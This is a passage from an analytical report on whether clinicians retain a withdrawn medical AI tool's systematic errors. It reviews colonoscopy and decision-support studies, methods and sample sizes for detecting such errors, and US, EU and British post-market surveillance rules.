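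Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. If doctors in a trial use AI with only some patients, their unaided performance may already have declined, which would make the AI look better. In the Polish centres, the detection rate was only about three percentage points higher in AI-assisted examinations than in unaided ones over the same months, and only because the unaided rate had fallen. If doctors in the trial of 685 patients had already been relying on AI, the same problem could affect its finding that AI raised detection by 14 percentage points.

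Even if the fall in detection rate is real and AI caused it, it would be deskilling and not necessarily retained error. A detection rate measures what doctors found and doesn't identify what they missed. To show retained error, Budzyń and colleagues would have needed to know which growths the software tended to overlook and whether doctors were now overlooking those same growths. They would also have needed to check for false alarms. If the software often marked harmless folds of tissue, doctors who had retained that error would remove normal tissue more often on AI-free days, which a falling detection rate can't show.

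Budzyń and colleagues' explanation also points to deskilling. They assume that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. This resembles the slow return to careful judgement that Vicente and Matute considered for the tissue-image task, and it should lead doctors to miss growths of every kind.

### Colonoscopy after the AI was taken away

The Polish centres kept using AI, and their AI-free days resembled scheduled downtime because the doctors knew the software would soon be back. A trial in Norway came closer to withdrawal. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 endoscopists who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor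 found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory confirmation.

| Endoscopists and measure | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced, adenomas | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 inexperienced, polyps of 5 mm or more | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

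Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly five points to a rise of about two, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible. The inexperienced doctors seem to have kept some of their improvement, but almost all of that remaining gain disappeared after adjustment for differences between patients.

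Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because deskilling wears off once doctors no longer have the AI. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so he is well placed to compare them, but other explanations are possible. AI hadn't helped the experienced Norwegian doctors, which suggests they never relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish fall could have been mostly in small growths. The Norwegian figures also combine all the examinations after removal, so a dip in the first few weeks might not show up in the average.

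The results for the inexperienced doctors are even harder to interpret. On average, the examinations they did after the AI was removed took place 17 months later than those they did before it was introduced. They had much more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A group of similarly inexperienced doctors who never had the AI would have shown how much improvement to expect from practice alone. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

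*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese hospital that had installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved even in the rooms without AI. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the hospital's team included developers of the software. The editorial also contrasts the result with the Polish study, mistakenly saying that the fall there was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when every endoscopist in that study was experienced.

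The Japanese study also prompted a dispute about a more specific error. Henry and East (2026) noted in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* that doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI, but only 0.7% in the rooms with it. They suggest that AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. *Reply to Henry and East* attributes the difference to small numbers and undetected differences between the patients, and points out that large cancers are easy to see without AI.

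The reply is probably right about the numbers. It reports 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it. In two matched groups of 2,356 patients each, these would be rates of 1.3% and 0.7%, a smaller gap than the published percentages suggest. Still, Henry and East have described the kind of pattern that could persist after AI is withdrawn. Doctors who had learned from AI to look for small growths might keep doing so without it. The Japanese data can't be used to test this, because the same doctors worked in rooms with and without AI and had no period entirely without it.

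In an October 2026 review, Sánchez found that the Polish study was the only direct evidence on unaided performance after exposure to AI. The overall picture is less alarming when the studies from Norway and Japan are included, because performance declined in only one of the three. That study had the shortest follow-up and a major disruption halfway through.

### When hospitals switched decision support off

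Hospitals used simpler decision-support software long before the current generation of AI. This software also advises clinicians on individual patients, but it applies written rules instead of learning from data. Some hospitals have studied what happened when they stopped using it.

Gifford, Vaeth and colleagues, in *Decision support during electronic prescription to stem antibiotic overuse* (2017), studied one such program in the US veterans' health system in Maryland. When a doctor tried to prescribe either of two antibiotics for a respiratory infection, the program checked whether guidelines supported the prescription. If guidelines didn't support it, the program withheld it and offered advice on keeping the patient satisfied without one, although the doctor could override the program.

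In May 2006, one of the two drugs, the fluoroquinolone gatifloxacin, left the market because of its effects on blood sugar. The health system replaced it with a similar drug, moxifloxacin, but kept the program off for the new drug to see whether doctors had learned the guidance after three and a half years. The table shows how often prescriptions followed the guidelines.

| Antibiotic | Program | January 2004 to May 2006 | May 2006 to December 2011 |
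|---|---|---|---|
| Fluoroquinolones | On, then off | 88.6% | 51.3% |
| Azithromycin | On throughout | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| All other antibiotics | Never on | 16.4% | 13.0% |

Doctors had evidently not absorbed all of the guidance. After the tool was switched off, 56 of 654 visits ended in an unwarranted fluoroquinolone prescription, compared with about nine expected at the earlier rate. Fluoroquinolone use also rose until it matched the national level. The published figures combine more than five years of data from after the switch-off, so they don't show how quickly doctors returned to their old prescribing habits.

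Removing the program may account for only part of the 37-point fall in fluoroquinolone compliance, because doctors may have been becoming less careful about guidelines in general. Compliance for azithromycin also fell, by 18.5 points, although the program was still running for that drug. Gifford and colleagues report that this fall was not significant, but a simple test on their published counts gives a p-value of about .03.

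The difference between the remaining 51.3% and the 13.0% for other antibiotics does not show that the program had a lasting benefit, because doctors choose different antibiotics for different illnesses. Prescriptions for a drug used mainly for pneumonia will usually comply with the guidelines whether or not a program has taught doctors anything. A better comparison would be with fluoroquinolone prescriptions before the program began, or at a similar health system without it.

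HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) summarises a randomised trial in Chicago by Lucia Petito and colleagues, which studied 371 clinicians at 60 primary care practices. For 18 months, some of the practices had software that discouraged three kinds of unnecessary care for older people, while the others served as a comparison group. The researchers then switched the software off and followed both groups for another year.

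Blood tests for prostate cancer increased again among clinicians who had lost the software, but not in the comparison group. Overtreatment of diabetes had been slightly less common in the software group, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the year. Unnecessary urine tests remained less common among the former users for the whole year. Habits that clinicians pick up from software can therefore last at least 12 months after they lose it, but may also fade sooner, even when the same clinicians used the same software.

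Clinicians may not be good judges of which of their habits have lasted. In *GP perspectives on a computer-assisted strategy to support PPI deprescribing*, an interview study about software that helped family doctors stop prescribing unneeded stomach-acid drugs, several doctors said they no longer used it because they had internalised its message. They may have, but their prescriptions weren't checked. The Maryland health system thought its own doctors might have done the same, but changed its view after looking at the records.

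All of these programs were meant to steer clinicians towards better care, so any lasting effect was a benefit. None of the studies tracked the programs' own errors, which might last for a shorter or longer time than good habits. Guidelines and colleagues support a good habit after the software is withdrawn, but they might help to correct an error. An error could also outlast the antibiotic program's effect, much of which may have come from making prescriptions harder to order. That obstacle disappeared with the program. If a radiologist has learned from a tool to see calcified arteries as suspicious, that judgement could remain after the tool is withdrawn.

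### The missing observation

The antibiotic program stopped because a drug left the market, the Chicago software because the trial's intervention had ended, and the Norwegian AI because the study plan required it. None of these tools was withdrawn for misleading clinicians, so nobody had a list of the tools' mistakes to look for afterwards.

A recall of an AI device would be a much better natural experiment. The manufacturer's notice would describe the fault and give the date of the recall, and hospitals that had never bought the device could serve as a comparison. Researchers would need records of clinicians' unaided decisions on the affected kind of case at both groups of hospitals, from before the device arrived until well after the recall. The studies of colonoscopy and prescribing do not include such records.

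Sánchez describes a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays, the program missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. These figures don't show which patients it consistently got wrong. Without knowing that, a hospital that switched the program off couldn't tell whether a doctor who later missed a case of sepsis was repeating the program's error or making a new one.

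## How a hospital could detect retained errors

To find out whether clinicians are repeating a withdrawn tool's errors, a hospital has to know what the errors were, who saw them, and how often clinicians who never used the tool make the same errors. Hospitals already keep much of this information, but some of it may be lost when the tool is removed.

### Describing the error

The tool's log should show what it advised on each case, when, and which version was running. The hospital can match these entries to final diagnoses, list the tool's wrong answers, and sort them by type of finding. For the mammography tool, false alarms on calcified arteries would make up far more of the list than if its errors were scattered across types of finding. Anyone who sorts a long list in enough ways will find some pattern by chance, so the hospital should look for patterns in half of the log and check them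 in the other half.

The log may be on the manufacturer's servers, in which case the hospital needs a copy before the contract ends. Better still, the hospital could keep the tool running after withdrawal and use its output to identify new cases on which it would have made its usual error. Nobody who reads scans should see this output, since the nurse practitioner at SickKids apparently learned from a model in a silent trial. Wang and Baiocchi propose this kind of silent recording in trials, to capture what an algorithm would have advised on cases where the clinician didn't see its advice.

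Missed disease is harder to find than false alarms. If neither the tool nor the radiologist noticed a cancer, the woman has no biopsy, and the log counts the tool's answer as correct until the cancer becomes apparent. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US medical-device regulator on testing software that marks suspicious spots on images, gives a similar case as an example of imperfect reference standard bias. This bias occurs when the method used to establish the true diagnosis misdiagnoses some patients.

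### Finding who saw the advice

The hospital needs to count the cases each clinician read with the tool, and how many of those the tool gave wrong advice on. The records may show only that the tool ran, not that anyone looked at the result. A radiologist might have hidden the tool's marks or finished the report before the marks arrived. Timestamps can identify results that arrived late, but they can't show whether the marks were hidden.

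A clinician listed as never exposed may also have used the same tool at another hospital, or picked up its errors from colleagues. Wang and Baiocchi warn that clinicians can influence one another's view of an algorithm, and suggest randomising whole sites where this is likely. A never-exposed group from another hospital is therefore a safer comparison than one from the same department, though its patients will probably differ more from those of the exposed clinicians.

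If clinicians who used the tool more also make more errors, the tool is more likely to be the cause. But the heaviest users may have been those least sure about calcium to begin with.

### Defining the affected cases

The affected cases are the kind the tool got wrong, such as cancer-free mammograms with calcified arteries. The hospital must identify them the same way for everyone, whatever the radiologist decided.

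To find arterial calcification, the hospital should have the images themselves checked, either by someone who doesn't know who read each one or by software other than the withdrawn tool. Searching the written reports for the term would find mostly the errors, because a radiologist who considers the finding harmless may leave it out, while one who considers it suspicious will mention it. The gap between reports and images can be large. In a public collection of chest X-rays examined in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (Puche-Sarmiento, 2026), labels drawn from reports identified only 1% of the enlarged hearts that experts confirmed on the images, mostly because the reports hadn't mentioned the heart's size.

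The hospital should also collect cases of harmless calcium elsewhere in the breast, to check whether the error has generalised, and ordinary cases that the tool handled well, to check for deskilling.

### Choosing a comparison

A hospital could compare clinicians who used the tool with clinicians who never used it over the same period, or with their own records from before the tool arrived. Clinicians who never used the tool may have different patients or training. The earlier records avoid that problem, but practice can change substantially from year to year, as *Validation is not enough* points out.

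Using both comparisons is better than using only one. Suppose former users of the tool now call 12% of harmless calcified arteries suspicious, while radiologists who never used it call 6% suspicious. If the rates before the tool were 7% and 5%, the former users' rate has risen by 5 points and the other group's by 1. The estimate of retained error is therefore 4 points, rather than the 6-point gap between the current rates. This assumes that without the tool, both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount.

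A change in case mix can still distort the result. If the hospital starts screening older women, it will see more calcified arteries and more false alarms, even if no radiologist reads differently. Dividing errors by the number of affected cases corrects for this, but not for affected cases becoming harder to judge. The hospital should compare cases of similar difficulty and check whether it has started sending the hard ones to particular readers.

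### An independent diagnosis

The hospital must score each decision against a reference diagnosis that comes from neither the tool nor its former users. Otherwise, it may count a retained error as a correct answer. According to *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025), evaluations of AI in radiology often use the radiologist's own report as the reference. That won't work here, because the report is the decision the hospital is trying to check.

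A biopsy is more independent, but radiologists decide who gets one. The fairest approach is probably for a panel to reread a random sample of affected cases from both groups, without knowing who read them first. The FDA advises against having a study's readers also establish the true diagnosis. In a study of retained errors, the clinicians who establish it should also never have used the tool.

Baltay and colleagues found that the AI's measured benefit depended on which reference they used to score the students. The AI raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% against the original labels. On the 27 knee X-rays the panel could classify, accuracy against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis found no significant difference. The apparent benefit came mostly from the 23 images the panel couldn't classify.

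Even the kind of error that students accepted from the AI depended on how the researchers classified those 23 images. Of the 354 accepted errors, 247 were false alarms when the images were counted as healthy, but all 533 were missed cases when they were counted as diseased. A hospital with many borderline cases could easily look for the wrong kind of retained error. A panel doesn't settle how to classify such cases either. The three readers in this study agreed only slightly on exact grades, and Baltay and colleagues don't claim that their panel was closer to the truth than the original labels.

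### Following decisions over time

The hospital should track both groups' error rates, perhaps every three months, and follow the same people throughout. If the clinicians who retained the most errors leave, the average error rate will fall even if nobody has unlearned anything. Once a replacement tool arrives, decisions are no longer unaided.

The definition of a disease can change during follow-up. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* reports that models trained on the old definition of sepsis performed erratically after international guidelines redefined it in 2016. If a hospital switched definitions during follow-up, clinicians could appear to start or stop making an error even if their decisions had not changed. The hospital should apply one definition to all cases, including the old ones.

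### How many cases it takes

If the true error rates on affected cases are 12% among former users and 6% among others, a hospital needs about 356 affected cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the former users' rate were 9%, the hospital would need about 1,200 per group.

Those figures treat every case as independent, but one radiologist's decisions tend to resemble each other. If each radiologist contributes 20 affected cases and the correlation between one radiologist's decisions is 0.1, the number has to rise by a factor of

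1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9,

which brings it to about 1,030 affected cases per group. If affected cases make up 5% of the workload, the hospital must draw on about 20,600 reads per group to find them.

Retained errors would be hard to detect from overall accuracy. An extra 6 points of error on 5% of cases raises the total error rate by only 0.3 points. If the error rate would otherwise be 6% across all cases, detecting a rise to 6.3% would take about 100,000 reads per group, even with every read treated as independent.

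Imperfect records further increase the numbers needed. If a fifth of the supposed former users never saw the tool's advice, the gap shrinks to 4.8 points and the starting figure of 356 rises to about 520. If instead the reference diagnosis is wrong in a random tenth of cases, the gap also shrinks to 4.8 points, but the figure rises to about 970 because the wrong diagnoses also add noise to both groups.

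The number of radiologists is the harder requirement to meet. At 20 affected cases each, a group would need about 52 radiologists to reach 1,030 cases, far more than most hospitals have reading mammograms. Collecting 100 cases from each would lower that number only to 39, and no number of cases would bring it below 36. Hospitals that used the same tool would have to pool their data.

Records from before the tool can reduce the number of radiologists needed, because they show how each one used to read. If each radiologist's tendencies are stable, about 32 per group would be enough, with 20 affected cases each from before the tool and 20 from after it. With 100 cases each in both periods, seven per group would be enough. But this calculation assumes that the tool changed everyone by the same amount, and the tissue-image experiments suggest otherwise. The 12% average could come from a quarter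 of the radiologists making the error 30% of the time while the rest stayed at 6%. A group of seven would then have about a 13% chance of including none of the radiologists who changed.

In that situation, looking at individuals would be more useful. If the hospital reviewed every radiologist who made four or more errors on 20 affected cases, it would catch about 89% of those with the 30% error rate and wrongly flag about 3% of the others. It would still need each radiologist's earlier record, or a group never exposed to the tool, to tell whether the habit came from the tool.

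A hospital that can't wait for 20 such cases per person could assemble a test set with known diagnoses. The FDA guidance warns that readers may behave differently when a disease is more common in a test than in practice, or when they know that no patient depends on the answer. Giving the same test to radiologists who never used the tool would help, since the test conditions would affect them in the same way.

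### Planning the comparison before the tool arrives

A hospital that plans ahead can create its own comparison group of clinicians who have never used the tool. Wang and Baiocchi designed a trial for this purpose, based on four effects that a tool can have on repeat users. The table illustrates these effects with invented error rates on calcified arteries: 6% for radiologists who have never had the tool, 20% for those using it for the first time, 30% for those who have had it throughout, and 12% for those who have just lost it.

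| Effect | People compared | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First-time users and people who never had the tool | 20 − 6 = 14 points |
| Habituation | Long-term users and first-time users | 30 − 20 = 10 points |
| Global | Long-term users and people who never had the tool | 30 − 6 = 24 points |
| Skilling | People who have just lost the tool and people who never had it | 12 − 6 = 6 points |

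The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect. The skilling effect is the closest to retained error, and dividing it by the global effect gives a retained share of 25%. Wang and Baiocchi define these effects for outcomes in general, so a hospital would need to calculate them separately for the affected cases. Otherwise, good habits learned from the tool could cancel out the bad habit in the results.

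To measure all four, they propose a "stepped double wedge" trial. Organisers randomly assign clinicians to have the tool throughout, never have it, gain it partway through, or lose it partway through, with the gains and losses on staggered dates. A radiologist who loses the tool in March is compared with colleagues who have never used it up to that point, so a change that affects everyone that month isn't mistaken for an effect of the withdrawal.

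When a tool's contract runs out, a hospital could stagger the withdrawal by removing the tool from each department on a randomly chosen date. This would be unethical if the hospital believed the tool was harming patients. The skilling effect covers only the first decision after the tool is withdrawn, so the hospital would need to keep following clinicians who lost it early to learn how long the errors last.

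The design needs many clinicians. Wang and Baiocchi simulated a tool that people follow more and more, and compared their design with a trial that randomly shows or hides the advice on each case. Their design estimated the global effect more accurately only with more than about 175 clinicians when repeated use changed behaviour strongly, and more than about 3,700 when it changed behaviour weakly. The median trial in their review had 89 participants. The simulations assumed no skilling effect, so they don't show how well the design would measure retained errors.

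Randomising each case is no substitute, though, because it would understate the harm on affected cases. If constant use would make radiologists 20 points more likely to follow the tool, showing the advice on half of the cases would produce only about half of that increase. The advice could also influence decisions on the cases where it isn't shown, so those cases aren't a reliable baseline. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) discusses a court trial in Wisconsin in which one judge saw a computer's risk score only on even-numbered cases. It points out that a judge who wants to be consistent might work out a pattern from the visible scores and apply it to the other cases.

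### Carry-over in reader studies

The same problem affects crossover studies, a design that Wang and Baiocchi found in 66 of the 274 trials they reviewed. Usually half of the readers start with the AI and half without it, and then they swap. According to the FDA guidance, this cancels out any effects of a particular session.

Practice and tiredness may cancel out because they affect the results similarly whether clinicians use the AI first or second, but a habit learned from the AI can affect their unaided work only if they use the AI first. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* gives the example of a treatment and a placebo. The treatment's effect can last into the placebo period and make the placebo seem to work, but a placebo given first is unlikely to affect the treatment period.

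With the invented error rates for calcified arteries, readers working without the AI would get 6% wrong if they had not yet used it and 12% wrong if they had. A crossover study would average these into an unaided error rate of 9%. If readers got 30% wrong with the AI, the study would report 21 points of harm instead of 24, and would miss the retained error altogether. Good habits learned from an AI would similarly make its benefit look too small.

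The gap between sessions is known as a washout period, and the FDA recommends at least four weeks. *Memory bias in observer-performance literature* (Haygood, Smith and Sun, 2018) reviewed 68 radiology experiments in which memory could have affected the result and found a median gap of 14 days. The paper cites evidence that readers have no conscious memory of the images after 50 days. Studies of non-medical pictures found that people forget most of them within a month, though they may still recognise the rest a year later.

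All of this evidence concerns memory for particular images, not habits. Nobody has established how long a washout must be to remove a habit learned from an AI, and other things have more time to change during a longer one.

*Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* shows how an earlier AI session can affect a baseline. Six radiologists read chest X-rays alone and then with one of two versions of a detection program, one tuned to miss less disease and the other to raise fewer false alarms. A month later, they read the same X-rays alone again, then with the other version. The researchers compared aided and unaided readings within each session but did not adjust for the radiologists having already used the program before the second session's unaided readings.

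The same design could have tested for carry-over, because the researchers randomised which version came first. If the habit lasts, readers who started with the more sensitive version should report more abnormalities when reading alone a month later than those who started with the less sensitive version. Six readers are too few to show much, but larger studies could use the method.

When researchers do check whether the order of sessions matters, they tend to look at overall results. In *A Breast Vision Pathology Foundation Model for Real-world Clinical Utility* (2026), the order affected pathologists' reading time and their confidence on biopsies, but not their accuracy. This finding is reassuring about accuracy in general but provides little evidence about errors on one kind of case.

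Crossover studies could detect retained errors with a few changes. Researchers could sort unaided errors by whether the session with or without the AI came first. They could also add new cases of the affected kind to the last session, so that they don't mistake memory of an image for a learned habit. A separate group that never has the AI, like the one He and colleagues included, would be even better.

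### How retained errors reach the next tool

Former users' decisions also become the baseline when a hospital tests the next tool. Suppose radiologists who never used the old tool would call 6% of harmless calcified arteries suspicious, while former users call 12% suspicious both before they get the replacement and while they use it. The replacement appears to do no harm, but it may be prolonging an error that would otherwise have faded.

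Developers also train new tools on clinicians' diagnoses. A model trained on reports by these former users would estimate a 12% chance that calcified arteries are suspicious, instead of 6%. The effect on its advice depends on the threshold the developer sets. A tool that flags anything above 50% would still not flag the arteries, but one that flags anything above 10% would now flag all of them. A modest error retained by clinicians could therefore fully reproduce the original tool's fault in a new one.

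No known study has traced an error all the way from a tool to its former users to the next tool. Related loops are better documented. *Fairness of artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes a loop in which clinicians accept an algorithm's wrong recommendations and the algorithm then relearns the same mistakes from what they accepted. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) considers systems that learn from whether clinicians accept or override their advice. When clinicians accept advice out of automation bias, such a system counts this as an endorsement. If it gives more weight to highly rated clinicians who share a bias, it amplifies that bias.

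A tool can also distort later data by changing what happens to patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical patient with failing lungs whose chance of survival a model puts at 9%. Doctors withhold an artificial lung because the figure is below 10%, the patient dies, and the death goes into the data for the model's next version. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed such loops mathematically and found that updating a model may worsen its performance even as the method of fitting it improves.

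The damage can be much greater when AI writes the records. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained models on chest X-ray reports that earlier models had written. By the fourth generation, agreement with the original interpretations was no better than chance. Clinicians should contaminate records far more slowly, because those who retain an error still get most cases right, and most clinicians may not have the error.

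*Clinical Model Autophagy* argues for tracking where records come from before training a model on them. Labelling reports as AI-written or AI-assisted would not catch retained errors, because former users make these errors in reports they write without the tool. The record would also have to show which tools the author had used before. For the affected cases, developers could instead rely on biopsy results, reports from before the tool arrived, or new readings by people who never used it.

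## What post-market surveillance covers after a tool is withdrawn

Post-market surveillance is medical-device law's system for catching harm that appears after a product goes on sale. Manufacturers collect and review data on a device's safety and performance, and regulators receive reports of serious problems. AI tools that analyse medical images count as devices in the United States, the European Union and Britain. But this system is poorly suited to catching retained errors, because it monitors devices, and clinicians make these errors after they have stopped using the device.

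The table shows how the main rules stood in December 2026.

| Rules | Data on clinicians' decisions | Automation bias | What users learn at a recall | Duties once the device is out of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting and recall rules | Not required | Not mentioned | The reason, the hazard and what to do with the product | Keeping records and reporting harm linked to the device |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | User feedback, not decisions | Not mentioned | The reason, the risks and what to do | Surveillance for the device's lifetime |
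| EU AI Act (August 2028 for devices) | Mainly the tool's performance | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it | That the provider is correcting or recalling the tool | Monitoring for the tool's lifetime |
| Britain's 2025 rules | User experience, not decisions | Not mentioned | The reason, the risks and what to do | Surveillance until the last device's expected lifetime ends |

### The United States

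*Medical Device Reporting* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires hospitals and manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. Within ten working days of its medical staff learning of the event, a hospital must report a serious injury to the manufacturer, or a death to both the manufacturer and the FDA. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report to the FDA, and must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again.

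A device counts as having contributed if it may have been a factor, including through user error. The definition doesn't require the device to have been on at the time, so a cancer missed by a clinician who no longer uses the tool could qualify. But the duty to report begins only when someone has information that reasonably suggests the device played a part. A hospital also doesn't have to report if its information would lead a qualified person, such as a physician or risk manager, to reasonably conclude that the device wasn't involved. Most people would probably rule out a tool that was switched off.

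Under the separate rules for recalls, a manufacturer that corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health must normally tell the FDA within ten working days. *Reports of corrections and removals*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), requires the manufacturer to report injuries that occurred "with use of the device", copies of all communications about the recall, and contact details for every customer that received the device. It doesn't require information about what users did after the recall.

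Many withdrawals are never reported to the FDA. Under the eCFR's *General Provisions* on corrections and removals, a manufacturer doesn't have to report an update that improves a device's performance without reducing a risk to health. It only has to keep a record of the change and its reasons for not reporting it. If a hospital lets its contract for a tool run out, the manufacturer doesn't have to keep even that record, because it hasn't corrected or removed anything.

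The eCFR's *Recall communications* advises manufacturers to keep recall notices brief, identify the product, explain the reason and the hazard concisely, and give instructions for handling the product. A notice about the mammography tool might therefore tell a hospital that the software misreads calcified arteries and that staff should stop using it. The guidelines don't call for the manufacturer to warn that radiologists may have picked up the same error, or for the hospital to tell everyone who used the tool.

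The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is guidance on which software the agency regulates as a device. In it, the FDA warns that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short, according to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm AGG. The guidance does not specify what a manufacturer must monitor after selling a product. It also leaves some software outside device surveillance. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on some software that recommends a specific antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history. Software that analyses medical images remains a device.

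### What the FDA has asked about monitoring AI

In *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked how manufacturers, hospitals and others measure the performance of AI devices in practice. Most of its questions were about metrics, data sources and performance drift, which is a change in how well a tool works as patients or practice change. The FDA also asked how clinicians' use of a device influences its performance over time, but not about retained error, which is an effect of the device on the clinician. Respondents could raise automation bias when answering a question about which training and design features keep use safe as systems evolve, but the request didn't mention that bias.

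Comments closed in December 2025. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, such as language models, and took comments until 19 October. The paper covers postmarket monitoring, but FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page announcing it, says the paper is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. A health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance.

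*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, describes three monitoring options from the FDA's paper. Manufacturers could repeat the tests a device passed before sale, have independent clinicians review a sample of its real inputs and outputs, or watch for drift. All three concern the device's output. Automation bias comes up in the proposed pre-sale tests of how a device communicates.

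The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a generative AI device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. If it does, clinicians may use more tools with undiscovered systematic errors. Closer monitoring might catch those errors sooner, but some clinicians could already have learned to make them by then.

### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review experience with each device throughout its lifetime. They must report serious incidents, including those that indirectly lead to death or a serious deterioration in someone's health. An incident can be a malfunction, a loss of performance, a use error caused by the device's design, inadequate information from the manufacturer or an undesirable side-effect. Surveillance includes feedback from users, but manufacturers don't have to study how clinicians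 make decisions without the device.

If a manufacturer recalls or corrects a device to prevent serious incidents, it must send users a field safety notice. The notice must explain the fault and its risks, and set out everything users should do. This could include checking the decisions of people who used the tool, but the Regulation doesn't specify that.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, but it covers oversight only while a system is in use. Article 26 requires hospitals and other deployers to assign competent, trained people to oversee the tool, to monitor how it works, and to keep the automatic logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. Six months could be too short to find errors that clinicians retained from the tool, because the hospital may have deleted the record of the tool's advice before a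 missed cancer is discovered.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a system's performance throughout its lifetime and check that the system still complies with the Act. Because compliance includes Article 14, a provider could reasonably collect data on whether clinicians follow wrong advice. This is the closest any of these rules comes to requiring data on clinicians' decisions. But those data would cover decisions made with the tool, and a study of former users would go well beyond the wording of Article 72.

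None of these three articles applies to AI medical devices yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes amendments that took effect in July 2026 and delayed the high-risk requirements. For AI in medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Lawmakers also rejected a proposal to move medical devices to a different part of the Act, so manufacturers will have to meet both its high-risk requirements and the Medical Device Regulation. Until August 2028, a hospital that withdraws an AI mammography tool will have no duties under Article 26.

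### Britain

*The Medical Devices (Post-market Surveillance Requirements) (Amendment) (Great Britain) Regulations 2024* (2024) came into force on 16 June 2025. They cover devices that go on sale or into service in England, Scotland or Wales from that date. The medical device regulator, MHRA (2025), explains in guidance with the same title that the regulations don't apply to devices that hospitals make for themselves. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

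The British definition of an incident suits diagnostic AI better than the European one because it expressly includes "an erroneous result provided by a diagnostic medical device" that informs a decision about treatment. The MHRA counts misdiagnosis and delayed diagnosis as indirect harm, and advises manufacturers to report when in doubt. According to the MHRA's *Summary of main changes introduced with the statutory instrument* (2025), the new rules also require manufacturers to report a use error that could have caused serious harm but did not.

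Relying on a wrong output can also count. The NHS's *Post-market surveillance of medical devices* gives the example of someone who enters the wrong value into a contraception app, trusts the incorrect result and becomes pregnant. In that example, as in the legal definition, the user has an output to rely on.

Surveillance duties can last for years after a tool is withdrawn, because they continue until the last device of that model reaches the end of the lifetime the manufacturer expected for it. If the last copy of the mammography tool went on sale in December 2026 with an expected lifetime of five years, surveillance would run until December 2031, even if every hospital switched the tool off in 2027. Until then, the manufacturer would have to keep updating its safety reports and watching for trends in incidents. It would also have to keep its surveillance records for at least ten years.

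The law therefore gives a manufacturer enough time to notice retained errors, but doesn't require it to look for them. Surveillance plans must cover complaints, feedback and users' experience of the device's safety and performance. A manufacturer could meet these requirements by asking radiologists whether the tool was easy to use and whether it made mistakes. Their answers would be a poor guide to whether the tool had misled them, because the most misled participants in the tissue-image experiments tended to rate the AI more highly.

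### One recall under each set of rules

Suppose a manufacturer discovers that its mammography tool systematically marks calcified arteries as suspicious and leaves a subtle kind of cancer unmarked. The manufacturer recalls the tool on 1 March, and every hospital switches it off that day. On 1 April, a radiologist who used the tool for two years reads two mammograms alone. The radiologist calls one woman back because of calcified arteries, and she has unnecessary tests. The radiologist misses the subtle cancer in the other woman, and doctors find it a year later, when it has spread.

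| Event | United States | European Union and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| A similar cancer missed in February, with the tool on | Reportable if someone suspects the tool contributed | Reportable as a serious incident |
| The cancer missed in April | Reportable if someone suspects the withdrawn tool contributed | Reportable only if a retained error counts as a side-effect |
| The needless tests in April | Not reportable, because the harm isn't a serious injury | Not reportable individually, because the harm isn't serious |

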